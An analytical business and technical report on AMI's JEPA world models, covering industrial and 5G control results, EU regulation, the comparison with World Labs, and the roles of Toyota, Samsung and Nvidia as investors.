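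He and colleagues got a more encouraging result for AMI when they trained the encoder only on spacecraft and server data, then fitted a small classifier to labelled data from the water plant. Their model's score fell only from 72.9 to 71.1, while PatchTST's fell from 70.6 to 54.3. LeCun told Manyika that he hopes to train a generic model on many sources and adapt it to problems with little data, "as long as the input representation does not vary widely". Industrial sensors vary a great deal, but the approach worked here across very different machines. The classifier still needed examples of anomalies, though, and a well-run factory may have very few.

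One finding counts against the argument against reconstruction. SC-JEPA has an extra network that reconstructs the sensor readings during training. When the researchers removed that network, the model nearly collapsed and its F1 fell to 14.8. The problem may be specific to this design, since TS-JEPA, which the researchers describe as purely predictive, did well. They recommend SC-JEPA only as decision support, not as an autonomous safety system.

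### Control of a small 5G network

*RAN-JEPA* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) went further and let a JEPA-based controller act on real equipment. Mobile operators can save electricity by putting radio cells to sleep when demand is low, but neighbouring cells then have to carry the traffic. The controller chose which of three cells to put to sleep, while a fourth always stayed on. The test used a real base station and an emulator that simulated up to 500 phones.

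This is quite close to an industrial problem because networks, like factories, have far more records of normal operation than of deliberate experiments. The researchers first trained the encoder on 30 million records from 264 base stations and on 180 days of measurements from their own equipment. Then they froze the encoder and trained a predictor on 90 days of data in which they switched cells off and on. With four cells and a record every five minutes, those 90 days produced only about 100,000 records.

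The paper compares RAN-JEPA with a simple rule and a small GPT-2-type network (an early language-model design, here trained on network data). All three used the same procedure for choosing actions. The table shows how much each controller could let cells sleep for the same extra congestion.

| Extra congestion time | RAN-JEPA | GPT-2 type | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5.5 percentage points | 17.4% | 16.8% | 8.5% |
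| About 7.0 percentage points | 21.1% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Most of the gain came from using a learned model at all. RAN-JEPA led the GPT-2 type by less than two points. It also used the 30 million extra records, while the researchers trained the GPT-2 type from scratch, so the comparison can't show whether the lead came from the JEPA design or the extra data. Wu and colleagues ran each setting nine times and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

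RAN-JEPA's forecasts were also barely better than assuming that the next hour would look like the last 15 minutes, with errors 97% to 100% as large. But that assumption would be useless for control because it gives the same forecast whatever the operator does. In one typical case, RAN-JEPA correctly predicted that a sleeping cell would lose all its users and that a neighbour would become busier. A buyer should therefore compare the model's decisions with those of the software already in the plant. Wu and colleagues did not test a commercial energy-saving system or measure electricity use.

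The evidence for other kinds of learned model has similar gaps. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026), who works for Liveline, used reinforcement learning to find good parameters for an ordinary PID controller in a simulated industrial process. Gu reports that the combination performed as well as the best learned controller and kept the reliability of PID. A factory could adopt this more easily than a full replacement, because the software that moves the valves stays the same.

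### Who may use the data

The maker of a machine, the factory that runs it and the supplier of its control software may each hold part of its data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives the user of a connected machine the right to obtain the data it generates and to have the maker send that data to another company. So an airline could ask an engine maker to send AMI the flight data from its engines. The maker could still protect trade secrets and wouldn't have to hand over its simulations or test-rig results.

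AMI could use such data only for purposes it had agreed with the airline. It would also need permission to train a universal model on the data, and it could not use them to help develop a competing engine.

Federated learning might make data owners more willing to let a model train on their data. Each company trains a shared model on its own computers and sends back changes to the model instead of the raw data. Those changes can still reveal something about the data, so a cautious manufacturer would want further protection. LeCun is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which is developing a large model this way (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Tapestry is separate from AMI, which has not announced that it will use the method.

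The finished model should be easier to run on the customer's premises. RAN-JEPA has about 260,000 parameters and takes up roughly one megabyte, so an ordinary plant computer could run it. V-JEPA 2's video encoder is almost 4,000 times larger. A customer that needs only temperatures, pressures and flows may not need a graphics chip or a connection to AMI's servers.

### Proof of safety and the EU's machinery rules

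A supplier also has to show that its model behaves safely on the customer's equipment. *Hamiltonian JEPA* (2026), a study confined to simulated control tasks, states that any physical use would need separate checks of safety, robustness and failure behaviour. A plant would probably let the model recommend settings to its operators for some months and compare the predictions with what happened. It could then let the model adjust targets within narrow limits, with the existing controllers and emergency shutdown still in place.

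This arrangement also simplifies the legal position. The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near. Software that only makes a paint line more efficient generally falls outside that requirement. It is less clear how the rule treats a model that learned from data but doesn't change after it is sold.

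The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. For AI built into regulated products, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2027. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028 and to reduce the overlap with the machinery rules. AMI's leaders expect "fairly universal" systems between 2029 and 2031, after the new date, so AMI should plan for both the AI Act and the machinery rules.

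Aircraft engines come under aviation law instead, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies them in the EU. Regulators expect a maker to trace control software back to written requirements, which is very hard for a network that learned its behaviour from data. Retraining the network to keep up with engine wear would change the certified software each time. An engine maker could use AMI's models for design and maintenance much sooner than for control, because its engineers would check every recommendation before it affected an engine in flight.

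## How does the plan differ from World Labs's?

World Labs already sells tools that make 3D scenes, mostly for design, film and games, while AMI plans to supply industrial companies with models that predict the results of actions. The two hardly compete for customers today. They are most likely to compete in robotics, because World Labs now also builds simulations for training robots and has run robots for an hour at a time without a failure.

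### From startup to part of AMD

Fei-Fei Li, known for creating the ImageNet image database that helped make modern AI possible, founded World Labs in 2024. The company had raised about $230 million before it raised another $1 billion in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). Autodesk supplied $200 million of the $1 billion and became an adviser to the company (Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding*, 2026). Architects and engineers use Autodesk's software to design buildings and machine parts, so the partnership could bring World Labs industrial customers as well as creative ones.

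The chipmaker AMD then agreed to buy the whole company for $8.2 billion in AMD shares, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*. It completed the purchase on 16 November 2026, and Li is now AMD's chief scientist. The price is about 1.8 times AMI's March valuation, but it is weak evidence that 3D scenes are a good business. AMD wants World Labs's researchers to help its engineers develop hardware, software and systems, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026).

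### Marble and what it costs

World Labs launched its first product, Marble, in November 2025. A customer gives it a description, photos, a video or a rough layout of boxes, and Marble generates a 3D place to move around in. The result is usually a set of Gaussian splats, which are small, soft-edged coloured ellipsoids that together look like a solid scene but have no hard surfaces. This Week in Robotic Learning's *The General Purpose World Model Labs* calls this a "weightless world" in which the visitor floats through things. Marble can also produce meshes, which are surfaces of joined polygons that physics software can use to calculate collisions.

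At launch, a free plan covered four scenes. Paid monthly plans cost $20 for 12 scenes, $35 for 25 with commercial rights, and $95 for 75 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Software developers can pay per scene instead. At the rates in World Labs' *Credits*, a standard scene costs $1.20, a draft 12 cents and a high-quality mesh $2.80. A developer could buy 1,000 standard scenes with high-quality meshes for about $4,000, plus a charge for any that need a panorama first.

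World Labs released a newer model, Atlas, to the public on 12 November 2026. Foroudian (2026), in *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*, recommends it to film and visual-effects teams, architects, game developers and robotics teams, mainly for early-stage work, and notes that the company has not published a full price list. The tools on World Labs' home page are mostly for creative work, such as planning camera paths, changing the lighting and exporting scenes to games.

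### Two kinds of customer

| | World Labs's scene tools | AMI's planned industrial models |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3D scenes, images and video | Predicted representations, used to choose actions |
| Main buyers | Designers, film-makers, game developers | Manufacturers, carmakers, aerospace and biomedical firms |
| Availability | On sale since November 2025 | No product yet |
| What the customer supplies | A description or a few photos | Sensor records and access to the machine |
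| How the customer judges it | By looking at the scene | By measuring results over weeks or months |

The last row explains much of the difference in timing. A designer can see within minutes whether a scene is good, and a bad one wastes about a dollar. The designer doesn't need to know how the model works or how often it fails for other people.

A plant manager can't judge a model that way. Suppose it is meant to cut a kiln's fuel use by 1%, but fuel use already varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3%. If the plant runs for n days with the model and n days without it, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is:

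standard error = 3% × √(2/n)

To stand out clearly, a 1% saving should be about twice the standard error, which requires n = 72. The trial would last 144 days, or nearly five months, and longer if the raw material changed halfway through. AMI would have to support the customer throughout, perhaps without being paid until the end.

The two companies also lack different kinds of data. Internet video is plentiful, but 3D data that records exact shapes and materials is far scarcer, as Li explains in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026). World Labs can partly fill this gap by commissioning or generating 3D data, while AMI depends on its customers' private records.

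World Labs has a product, Marble, but may not have found its market. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report from September, describes Marble's demonstrations as displays of capability more than a focused product. In the same report, AMI's Michael Rabbat said his company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans.

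### Li's three kinds of world model

Li's essay starts from a loop that researchers have long used to describe how an agent, such as a person or a robot, interacts with the world. The agent's action changes the state of the world, meaning every object's position, speed and other properties. The agent never sees the full state, so it chooses its next action using only observations, such as camera images.

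She sorts world models by which part of this loop they output. Renderers output observations, as pixels for people to look at. Simulators output the state, in enough detail for people and programs to work with. Planners output actions. For a cup on a table, a renderer would draw the cup from any angle, a simulator would calculate where it goes when someone pushes it, and a planner would output the movements a robot's hand should make to pick it up.

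Li classes Marble as partly a renderer and partly a simulator, because it produces both splats and collision meshes. AMI's whole system would be a planner. The JEPA inside it is harder to classify. It predicts what happens next, as a simulator does, but it deliberately leaves out much of the state and outputs numbers that an engineer can't read directly.

LeCun uses the term "world model" more narrowly than World Labs does. He told a podcast that a world model lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to the Associated Press's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). A Marble scene that a visitor can only look around doesn't meet that definition, because nothing in it responds to a push. LeCun also objects to treating video generators as world models.

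Li shares much of LeCun's skepticism about video. She writes that renderers' outputs "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, she gives the example of an image of a new hospital wing that looks beautiful but doesn't show whether the structure is sound.

They disagree mainly about simulators. Li considers them the most important of the three because a model that has mastered simulation can supply both the pictures and the predictions that a planner needs. She hopes that one model will eventually do all three jobs. LeCun rejects world simulators too. A detailed simulation can serve many robots and tasks, since nobody has to decide beforehand which details will matter, but a JEPA can compare thousands of plans with much less computation.

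She also acknowledges that a generated simulation can look right but have the wrong scale, or surfaces that pass through one another, which makes its physics nonsensical. An architect might never notice that a shelf is 5% too deep, but a robot arm could hit it.

### What Atlas has shown

World Labs says its Atlas model can generate imaginary scenes, reconstruct real ones and help robots plan (*Atlas*, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the real target was accurate simulation for robot training.

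Atlas reconstructs a place from ordinary photos and invents whatever they don't show. In one demonstration, researchers gave it one photo of a garden and asked for an aerial view. Atlas got the garden right but made up the buildings around it. Adding a second photo corrected the cottage, and adding a third corrected the main house. Invented parts may improve a film set, but in a model of a factory, an invented doorway could send a robot into a wall. The customer would therefore need to know which parts came from photos.

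World Labs also measured how accurately Atlas locates points in 3D. Its average error across seven public datasets was about 2.5%, or roughly 25 cm for a point ten metres away. The best of five specialised models averaged 2.9%. Atlas's error was about 1.2% on ScanNet's indoor scenes and 6% on KITTI's street scenes, which were filmed from a car. Such a model could help someone rehearse a robot's route down a wide warehouse aisle, but not check whether a machine has 5 cm of clearance.

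For robot navigation, the researchers filmed two large places with a phone and used only 24 frames of each. They then moved simulated robots along different paths while Atlas generated what the robots' cameras would see. This could save a lot of expensive scanning, but it doesn't show that Atlas can plan, because the demonstration didn't test choosing a route. World Labs gave no success rates for robots in the announcement.

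### Training robots in copies of real workplaces

World Labs' stronger robot results come from a separate workflow that it calls real-to-sim-to-real. It bought SceniX, a robot-simulation company, in July 2026 and published the results a week later (World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots*, 2026).

The team first records a real robot, its surroundings, the objects it handles and some demonstrations of the task, and builds a simulation from these recordings. It checks the simulation by running the same movements on the real and simulated robots and comparing the results. It then varies the lighting, clutter, friction and object positions to create thousands of versions of the task. The team trains a policy, the network that controls the robot, on these versions and then transfers it to the real robot.

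World Labs reported five tasks in which robots ran for an hour without anyone stepping in. The robots routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged and unplugged cables, moved test tubes, and picked single markers and pencils out of a pile. Their policies were trained entirely in simulation. The cable tasks are particularly impressive because cables bend in ways that are hard to simulate.

These results look much better than those of JEPA systems, the best of which completed 64 of 120 attempts in November's tests. The comparison is rough, because World Labs built a simulation to match each task and could train its policies far more. But a manufacturer with one repetitive job would care more about the result than about how general the method is.

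An hour is still a short test. World Labs gave the length of each run but not the number of attempts. If a robot made 60 attempts in its hour and all succeeded, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 24 failures in a shift of 480 parts. The results also came out five weeks before World Labs introduced Atlas, so they are evidence for SceniX's workflow and not for Atlas.

The workflow can also test policies in simulation before they reach a robot. In a task where two arms pass a cube between them, the researchers tested each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real machine. Versions that did better in simulation also did better in reality. Robot developers could save a lot of time by discarding weak versions without running them on hardware.

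The method is less certain for choosing between two good versions. At a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 2,000 trials but 8 points with 100. The simulation may rank two versions whose real test results are too close to separate, and nobody would know whether the ranking was right. A buyer could run more real trials of the last two or three candidates.

### How far the two companies compete

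Suppose a carmaker wants a robot to plug in cables. World Labs's method would be to simulate the workstation, train a policy in the simulation and install that policy on the robot, which could then act without searching through plans. If the connector changed, someone would have to update the simulation and probably train the policy again. AMI's method would be to run the world model on the robot, so that it could plan for a new goal without retraining. That flexibility would help a factory that changes products every week, but JEPA systems aren't yet reliable enough for factories to benefit from it.

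The companies are developing competing solutions to the same problem, though neither has a robot product on its public price list. World Labs says any robotics team can use its workflow, but its home page offers only the scene tools and a way for developers to build on them. The two don't compete in modeling kilns, engines and chemical plants, because World Labs has shown nothing that predicts temperatures, pressures or wear.

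The two companies could help each other. JEPA systems such as RS-JEPA need a lot of practice, which World Labs's simulations could provide, so AMI might become a World Labs customer before it becomes a competitor.

AMD's ownership of World Labs could cause AMI more trouble than Marble does. When World Labs announced the sale, it promised "widely accessible open models" as part of a common plan with AMD. AMD makes its money from chips, so it can afford to give a model away if that helps sell more chips. AMI has no chips to sell and will eventually have to charge for its models or for adapting them.

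## What do Toyota, Samsung and Nvidia bring, and what do they want?

Toyota and Samsung could give AMI factories to work in, machine data and its first industrial contract, and Nvidia could supply chips and contacts among robot makers. But none of the three has announced anything beyond an investment. Toyota and Samsung also back or use technology that competes with AMI's, and Nvidia sells competing technology.

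### What is on record

Owning shares in AMI doesn't oblige a company to use AMI's technology. A stated plan to work together doesn't either, though it shows interest. A signed contract normally settles who pays, what each side delivers and who may use the data.

The funding announcement on Cathay Capital's website names 26 investors but does not mention individual sums, board seats or rights to AMI's technology. SBVA, a venture capital firm in Seoul, reported investing €30 million (SBVA, 2026). That is about 3.4% of the money raised and would buy roughly 0.8% of the company.

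Toyota, Samsung and Nvidia may have invested more or less than that, but their stakes are probably small too. French Tech Journal's directory of AMI's backers lists 71 investors, although it counts a few people both personally and through their firms. If 71 investors had split the new shares equally, each would own about a third of 1% of AMI. The directory lists a board seat for Dana Settle of Greycroft, one of the five lead investors, but none for any industrial company.

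| Investor | Sum invested | Stated plan to work with AMI | Announced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, through Toyota Ventures | Not disclosed | LeCun named Toyota as a first partner | None |
| Samsung Electronics | Not disclosed | LeCun named Samsung as a first partner | None |
| Nvidia | Not disclosed | None announced | None |
| SBVA | €30 million | Trials with large companies in Asia | None |

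LeCun told WIRED that AMI would work first with partners such as Toyota and Samsung. This is the best public evidence that either company plans to use the technology, but he represents the seller and was announcing its funding that day. Neither company has announced a project since.

### Toyota

Toyota runs three investment businesses, according to its software subsidiary (Woven by Toyota, 2025). Toyota Ventures, based in California, backs very young companies in fields that include AI, space, materials and hydrogen. Woven Capital invests in companies that are already growing. The third, which Toyota set up in Tokyo in 2025, makes strategic investments that fit Toyota's business priorities. It has no fixed term, because each investment lasts as long as the collaboration does.

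Toyota's money for AMI therefore came from the arm least connected to Toyota's own plans. *We are Explorers Seeking Disruptors and Innovators* says that Toyota Ventures looks for both profit and usefulness to Toyota, but that "financial returns must precede strategic value". The firm lists AMI among more than 80 companies, including makers of rockets and batteries. One of its funds had $150 million to invest, a tenth of which would have bought about 0.3% of AMI.

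Toyota Ventures can still introduce AMI to people at Toyota Motor. Gill Pratt, who sits on the venture firm's board, is Toyota Motor's chief scientist, and two of the firm's coordinators came from Toyota Motor to connect startups with the parent company. The firm's corporate engagement director, Carlo Cruz, began at Toyota as a paint-shop engineer and later led a team that evaluated new factory technology. If AMI wanted to try its models on a paint line, Cruz would know whom to contact and what problems could arise.

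Toyota sells about ten million vehicles a year, so a world model that cut the cost of each by $10 would save it about $100 million annually. That is probably far more than Toyota Ventures could expect to earn from a small stake in AMI. Toyota therefore has a good reason to become a customer if the technology works, whether or not it owns shares.

Toyota can make a stronger commitment when it wants a startup's technology for a known purpose. In June 2026, Toyota Motor itself bought a minority stake in Tier IV, a Japanese developer of self-driving software, and at the same time signed a memorandum on technology collaboration, according to *Toyota backs Tier IV in level 4 autonomous vehicle push* (Vimal, 2026). The memorandum means that managers at Toyota have agreed on a subject to work on, though such memoranda are usually not binding orders. No one has announced a similar agreement for AMI.

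Toyota also has its own robot technology. The Toyota Research Institute helped to develop Diffusion Policy, the imitation method that slightly outscored the JEPA system LeWAM in tests on a physical robot. Popa (2026) reports in *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and no legs* that Walden, a Toyota spin-out, launched in July 2026 with $300 million and a valuation of $1.1 billion. Walden's factory humanoids roll on wheels, which work well on flat floors and mean the robots don't have to balance.

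Toyota Ventures lists Walden in its portfolio too. Walden might buy a world model from AMI to help its robots plan, and Toyota could easily introduce the two companies. But a Toyota plant that wants robots soon already has a supplier in Walden, and AMI has no product to install.

Toyota can also experiment with JEPAs without AMI. Researchers at its North American research arm helped write the JEPA-Shield study of simulated parking, which started from LeWorldModel, an academic model. AMI would have to offer Toyota something its own researchers can't get from published work, such as a much larger model or engineers who can adapt a model to a plant.

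AMI would also find Nvidia working with Toyota. Nvidia announced in July 2026 that it would supply the carmaker with AI hardware and software for car factories, traffic management and smart cities, according to the Thai news site RYT9. The two companies have worked together for about a decade, beginning with self-driving cars. The new agreement also covers robotics, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (*輝達布局日本物理 AI 市場，擴大與 Toyota 合作*, 2026).

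### Samsung

According to Bloomberg, the Samsung company that invested is Samsung Electronics, which makes chips, phones and home appliances. Nine days before AMI announced its funding, Samsung (2026) published a plan to turn all its plants into "AI-driven factories" by 2030. It will simulate its manufacturing with digital twins and use AI agents to manage quality, production and logistics. It is also introducing robots to run production lines, carry materials and assemble parts, and will send others into places too dangerous for people.

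A chip plant is in principle a very good place for a world model. A wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, goes through hundreds of steps, and the machines record temperatures, pressures and gas flows throughout. Engineers often can't test the finished chips until weeks after a step went wrong. An action-conditioned model could predict how a longer etch or a cooler chamber would affect the chips, so the plant could adjust the next step instead of finishing a bad wafer.

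Samsung has more to gain from using a good model than from owning a small stake in AMI. Suppose a plant's chips bring in $500 million a month when 80% of them work. Raising that share to 81% would add $6.25 million a month, or $75 million a year, with almost no extra production cost. If Samsung had invested as much in AMI as SBVA did (about $35 million), its shares would have to more than triple in value to produce a one-time gain of $75 million.

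AMI might also sell its planned wearable assistant through Samsung's devices. Samsung's own AI models serve more than 400 million devices, according to NVIDIA (2025). A fee of 25 cents a device on 400 million devices would come to $100 million. But Samsung is used to developing such models itself, and would probably buy one from AMI only if AMI's did something clearly new, such as remembering what the wearer had seen over several days.

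#### The agreement with Mistral

In September 2026 Samsung chose another Paris company, Mistral, for AI in its chip business. Samsung (2026) said it would use Mistral's products, including the language model Mistral Large, to build customised models for designing and making semiconductors. Intended uses include detecting defects and getting more out of the equipment. Samsung also led Mistral's latest funding round, which Han, a reporter at the Korean news outlet Edaily, put at €3 billion. Samsung did not disclose how much it invested (MLex, *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking*, 2026).

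The announcement showed an industrial investor's commitment by naming the product, the division that would use it and some of the jobs it would do. Han also reports that the partners will combine Mistral's models with manufacturing data from Samsung's chip division, the kind of private data that AMI needs most.

Samsung's stake in AMI didn't commit Samsung to buying only from AMI, and there is no public sign that it gave AMI first refusal. But Samsung hasn't necessarily rejected world models. Mistral had a model that Samsung could install in September, when AMI had none. An LLM can also do useful work in a chip plant that AMI doesn't plan to do, such as searching maintenance reports or writing analysis software. Samsung could add a world model later, much as Nabla plans to run one alongside its LLMs.

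The agreement could still make AMI's job harder. Connecting a model to a plant's machines and cleaning up the records takes a long time, and Mistral's engineers will learn how Samsung's data are organised while they do it. If Mistral's customised models predict defects well enough, AMI will have to show that a world model is better by enough to justify a second supplier.

Samsung also insisted that sensitive data stay entirely within its own infrastructure, and AMI should expect the same condition from any chipmaker. AMI would need a version of its model that runs on the customer's computers, and a contract that lets AMI take some of what that version learns out of the customer's infrastructure. Without that contract, Samsung would get a better model of its own plant, but AMI couldn't use the results to improve its universal model.

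#### Nvidia inside Samsung's plants

Samsung had already made extensive plans with Nvidia. In October 2025 the two companies announced a computing centre for chip manufacturing that would use more than 50,000 Nvidia graphics chips. Samsung uses Omniverse, Nvidia's simulation software, to build digital twins of its plants so it can plan operations, spot anomalies and predict when machines will need maintenance. For its robots it uses Isaac Sim, a simulator built on Omniverse and on Cosmos, Nvidia's family of world models.

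NVIDIA also reports a twentyfold speed-up in computational lithography, which calculates how to shape the patterns that light prints on a wafer. That gain came from running known physics on faster chips. AMI would do better to look for steps that Samsung's equations describe poorly, because a learned model adds little where a faster calculation already gives the right answer.

Samsung and Nvidia depend on each other. Samsung has supplied memory for Nvidia's graphics chips since the first one in 1995, and it builds its factories on Nvidia's software. A startup with a better planning model could supply one component, but it is much less likely to replace Nvidia's software as the base for Samsung's factories.

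### Nvidia

Nvidia would like AMI to succeed but doesn't much need it to, because it can also profit from AMI's spending on chips. Training large models on video takes a lot of computing, and most AI companies use Nvidia's chips for it. For example, if Nvidia invested $35 million, AMI spent $100 million on Nvidia's products, and Nvidia kept 70% of that after direct production costs, its gross profit would be $70 million. That would be twice its investment, even if AMI's shares became worthless. If AMI rented the chips from a cloud company, Nvidia would receive less of the money, and later.

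For this reason, an investment by Nvidia is weaker evidence of faith in AMI's technology than the same sum from an investor with nothing to sell to AMI. Nvidia's other investments also support a cautious reading, because it has bought stakes in the LLM developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and so has financed both sides of LeCun's argument about how to build intelligent machines. Its investment arm also joined Amazon and AMD's investment arm in a €267 million round for Odyssey, another startup whose models simulate the physical world (The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026)).

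Nvidia and AMD both backed World Labs too. World Labs began adapting its models to train and run on AMD's chips in 2025, and in September 2026 it signed an agreement to join AMD. AMD agreed to pay in its own shares, so any stake that Nvidia still held would become shares in its main rival in graphics chips. Nvidia's investment in AMI therefore wouldn't necessarily keep AMI on Nvidia's hardware.

#### Cosmos and the robot makers

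Nvidia is an investor in AMI and a likely supplier, but its Cosmos models also make it a competitor. According to Sacra's *NVIDIA Investor and Competitor to AMI*, Nvidia offers Cosmos models for prediction, world generation and reasoning, along with Omniverse and ready-made procedures for producing training data for robots and self-driving cars. Nvidia published the paper on Cosmos 3, the latest version, in June 2026.

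A company with 500 recordings of a robot unloading boxes in daylight could use a generative world model to produce versions with dim light, torn boxes or a cluttered floor, then train the robot's controller on all of them. Nvidia lets developers download its Cosmos models and makes money when they buy chips to run them, but AMI can't make money this way.

The robot companies Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Skild AI were early users of Cosmos. Sacra points out that these are the kind of companies that might otherwise buy their robots' intelligence from AMI. By combining Nvidia's tools with data from their own robots, they may not need to. Japanese companies are also using Cosmos to bring robots and other intelligent machines into manufacturing, transport and infrastructure, according to TechNews.

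AMI's best technical argument against Cosmos is planning speed, since V-JEPA 2-AC planned many times faster in Meta's tests. Speed matters a great deal if the robot has to wait while the model runs, but much less to someone who uses Cosmos overnight to make training videos for a controller that will later act without a world model. AMI therefore has the most to offer where a machine must plan for new situations as they arise, and less where a robot repeats a task it can practise in advance.

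An efficient world model could increase Nvidia's sales if it made robots useful enough for many more companies to buy them, since each robot needs a chip. Samsung already uses Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for humanoid robots. Nvidia could earn money from robots running a JEPA, as it does from data centres running Cosmos.

Confidentiality is the harder problem for AMI. According to ClawBeat's summary of a September TechCrunch report, world-model companies are secretive in order to delay competition. Having Nvidia as a shareholder may make that secrecy harder to maintain. An investor with under 1% usually sees financial reports but not research plans, but companies can agree on wider rights, and AMI has not published the terms. Before handing over any data, a robot maker that competes with one of Nvidia's other investments might reasonably ask what AMI tells its shareholders.

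### The other industrial backers

The Dassault family's holding company, Groupe Industriel Marcel Dassault, is the most obvious partner for AMI's aerospace plans. It controls Dassault Aviation, which builds fighter aircraft and business jets. It is also the largest shareholder in Dassault Systèmes, which makes software that engineers use to simulate products and factories. Dassault Systèmes could build AMI's models into that software and sell them to its existing customers. It could also see a learned model of a whole factory as a threat to its own products.

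Several other backers are in retail or shipping. The Mulliez family's companies include the supermarket chain Auchan and the sports retailer Decathlon. ZEBOX Ventures belongs to the shipping group CMA CGM, and Singapore's Sea owns the shopping platform Shopee. All of them could use robots in warehouses, where a failed grasp usually wastes a few seconds rather than ruining a part. That makes them more realistic early users of a JEPA-controlled robot than a car plant.

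Publicis is an advertising group, with no machinery for AMI to model. It may have invested for the expected return, or because of AMI's longer-term plans for consumer products. A big company can back AMI without being an industrial customer.

SBVA has the most specific plan for industrial trials. It intends to set up proofs of concept, small tests of whether a technology works for a given purpose, between AMI and major corporations in Asia. Doosan and the online retailer Coupang have invested in one of the three SBVA funds that bought AMI shares. Doosan's companies make robot arms and gas turbines, so Doosan could test both of AMI's main industrial ideas. But SBVA owns no factories and has not named a company that has agreed to a trial.

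LeCun has been courting the same region. In Seoul in October 2026, he said Korea could do a lot to advance AMI's technology because of its manufacturing strength and supply of talent, Nam reported. At the same event, Ha Jung-woo, a senior official on Korea's presidential AI council, urged countries and companies to pool technology, data and expertise. Samsung had signed with Mistral a month earlier, but Korea has many other manufacturers.

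Some of AMI's investors have ties to its leaders. French Tech Journal lists LeCun and his co-founder Pascale Fung as advisers to Alpha Intelligence Capital, one of the investors. Min Lin, who runs AMI's Singapore office, was a principal research scientist at Sea, another investor. Neither link is improper, and investors often back people they know, but these investments are weaker evidence that outsiders examined the technology and liked it.

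### First customers or small bets?

Sacra's *Investors as Design Partners* takes a hopeful view of the industrial investors. It argues that the hardest part of AMI's business is getting into real factories and vehicles early enough to shape the product around live data, rather than training the model, and that these investors can provide that access. Sacra writes that these "are not passive financial relationships", but in the next sentence it calls the investors "potential" design partners, and the public evidence supports no more than that.

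Alternatively, these companies may hold small stakes in many approaches because nobody knows which will work. Toyota Ventures also backs Decart, whose interactive generative models belong to the family LeCun criticises. (Decart has raised $453 million in all, according to Clera's *Toyota Ventures*.) Samsung has invested in Mistral, and Nvidia has stakes across the industry as well as its own Cosmos models. For companies of this size, a few tens of millions of dollars is a cheap way to learn early whether LeCun is right.

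These readings are compatible, since a company can make a small bet first and become a customer later. But if AMI releases a good factory model in 2029, Toyota and Samsung can license it whether they invested or not. The investors' stakes help AMI commercially only if the companies also provide something sooner, such as a test site, data or engineers' time. None of the three has announced any of these.

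The evidence so far favours the view that AMI is a small bet for Nvidia and Toyota Ventures. Samsung is harder to judge, because LeCun named it as a first partner and its ambitious factory programme could use AMI's models. Samsung's agreement with Mistral shows that it will sign a detailed contract with a young AI company when it sees something it can use.

The hopeful reading would be more convincing if Toyota Motor or Samsung's chip division signed an agreement with AMI, because either would have to provide engineers and a production line for the work, while a venture arm only has to provide money. An agreement that gave AMI both sensor records and permission to change a machine's settings would be better still, since AMI needs both.

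Payment would help show whether a company finds AMI's model valuable or is merely interested in it. A free trial takes some staff time, but a company might agree to one simply to please LeCun. If Samsung paid for a trial at one plant and then paid to add a second plant, the first trial probably saved it money. The most useful evidence would come from comparing AMI's model with the existing software over several months, using a measure of success chosen in advance.

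Other news would be much weaker evidence. The same investors may buy more shares in AMI's next round because they expect the price to rise or want to keep their stakes from shrinking when AMI issues new shares. A joint appearance at a conference requires even less commitment. AMI's timetable gives it until March 2027 to begin talks with corporate partners, so silence until then would be unsurprising. If Toyota and Samsung have still announced nothing by the end of 2027, it would be fair to treat them as financial investors.

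### Would Toyota's stake put off other carmakers?

Another carmaker might fear that anything it gives AMI will reach Toyota. A small shareholder has no automatic right to see customers' data, and AMI can forbid such access in its contracts. AMI could also let an outside auditor check who opens the files. Toyota's stake alone is a manageable problem if it is as small as it seems and carries no special rights.

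Like Toyota, the investor 1st Kind has a link to cars. French Tech Journal describes it as part of the Peugeot family office's venture activity, and the Peugeot family is a major shareholder in Stellantis, which makes Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep vehicles. A manager at the venture arm of LG, one of Samsung's main rivals in electronics, invested personally.

AMI's goal of a universal model creates a more serious conflict. If a rival's data improve that model, Toyota can benefit by licensing the model, without seeing the data. Suppose a model trained on one carmaker's plants saves it $20 a car, while a model trained on two rivals' plants saves each of them $30. Sharing saves each carmaker more, but one that keeps its model to itself has a $20 advantage over a rival that has none, which it may prefer in a price war. Toyota has the same reason to withhold its own data, since they would help its rivals.

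Federated learning, which LeCun promotes through Project Tapestry, should reduce the fear of leaks because the raw data stay with their owners. But it is meant to give every participant a model that has learned from all of them, so it doesn't help a company that doesn't want its rivals to improve.

AMI could instead keep a shared base model and train a private addition for each customer. This would be much easier to sell to competing manufacturers. The base model would have to learn mainly from internet video, public data and whatever records customers agreed to share, such as records of common pumps and motors that give nobody an advantage. The model would become universal more slowly, and AMI would do more work for each customer.

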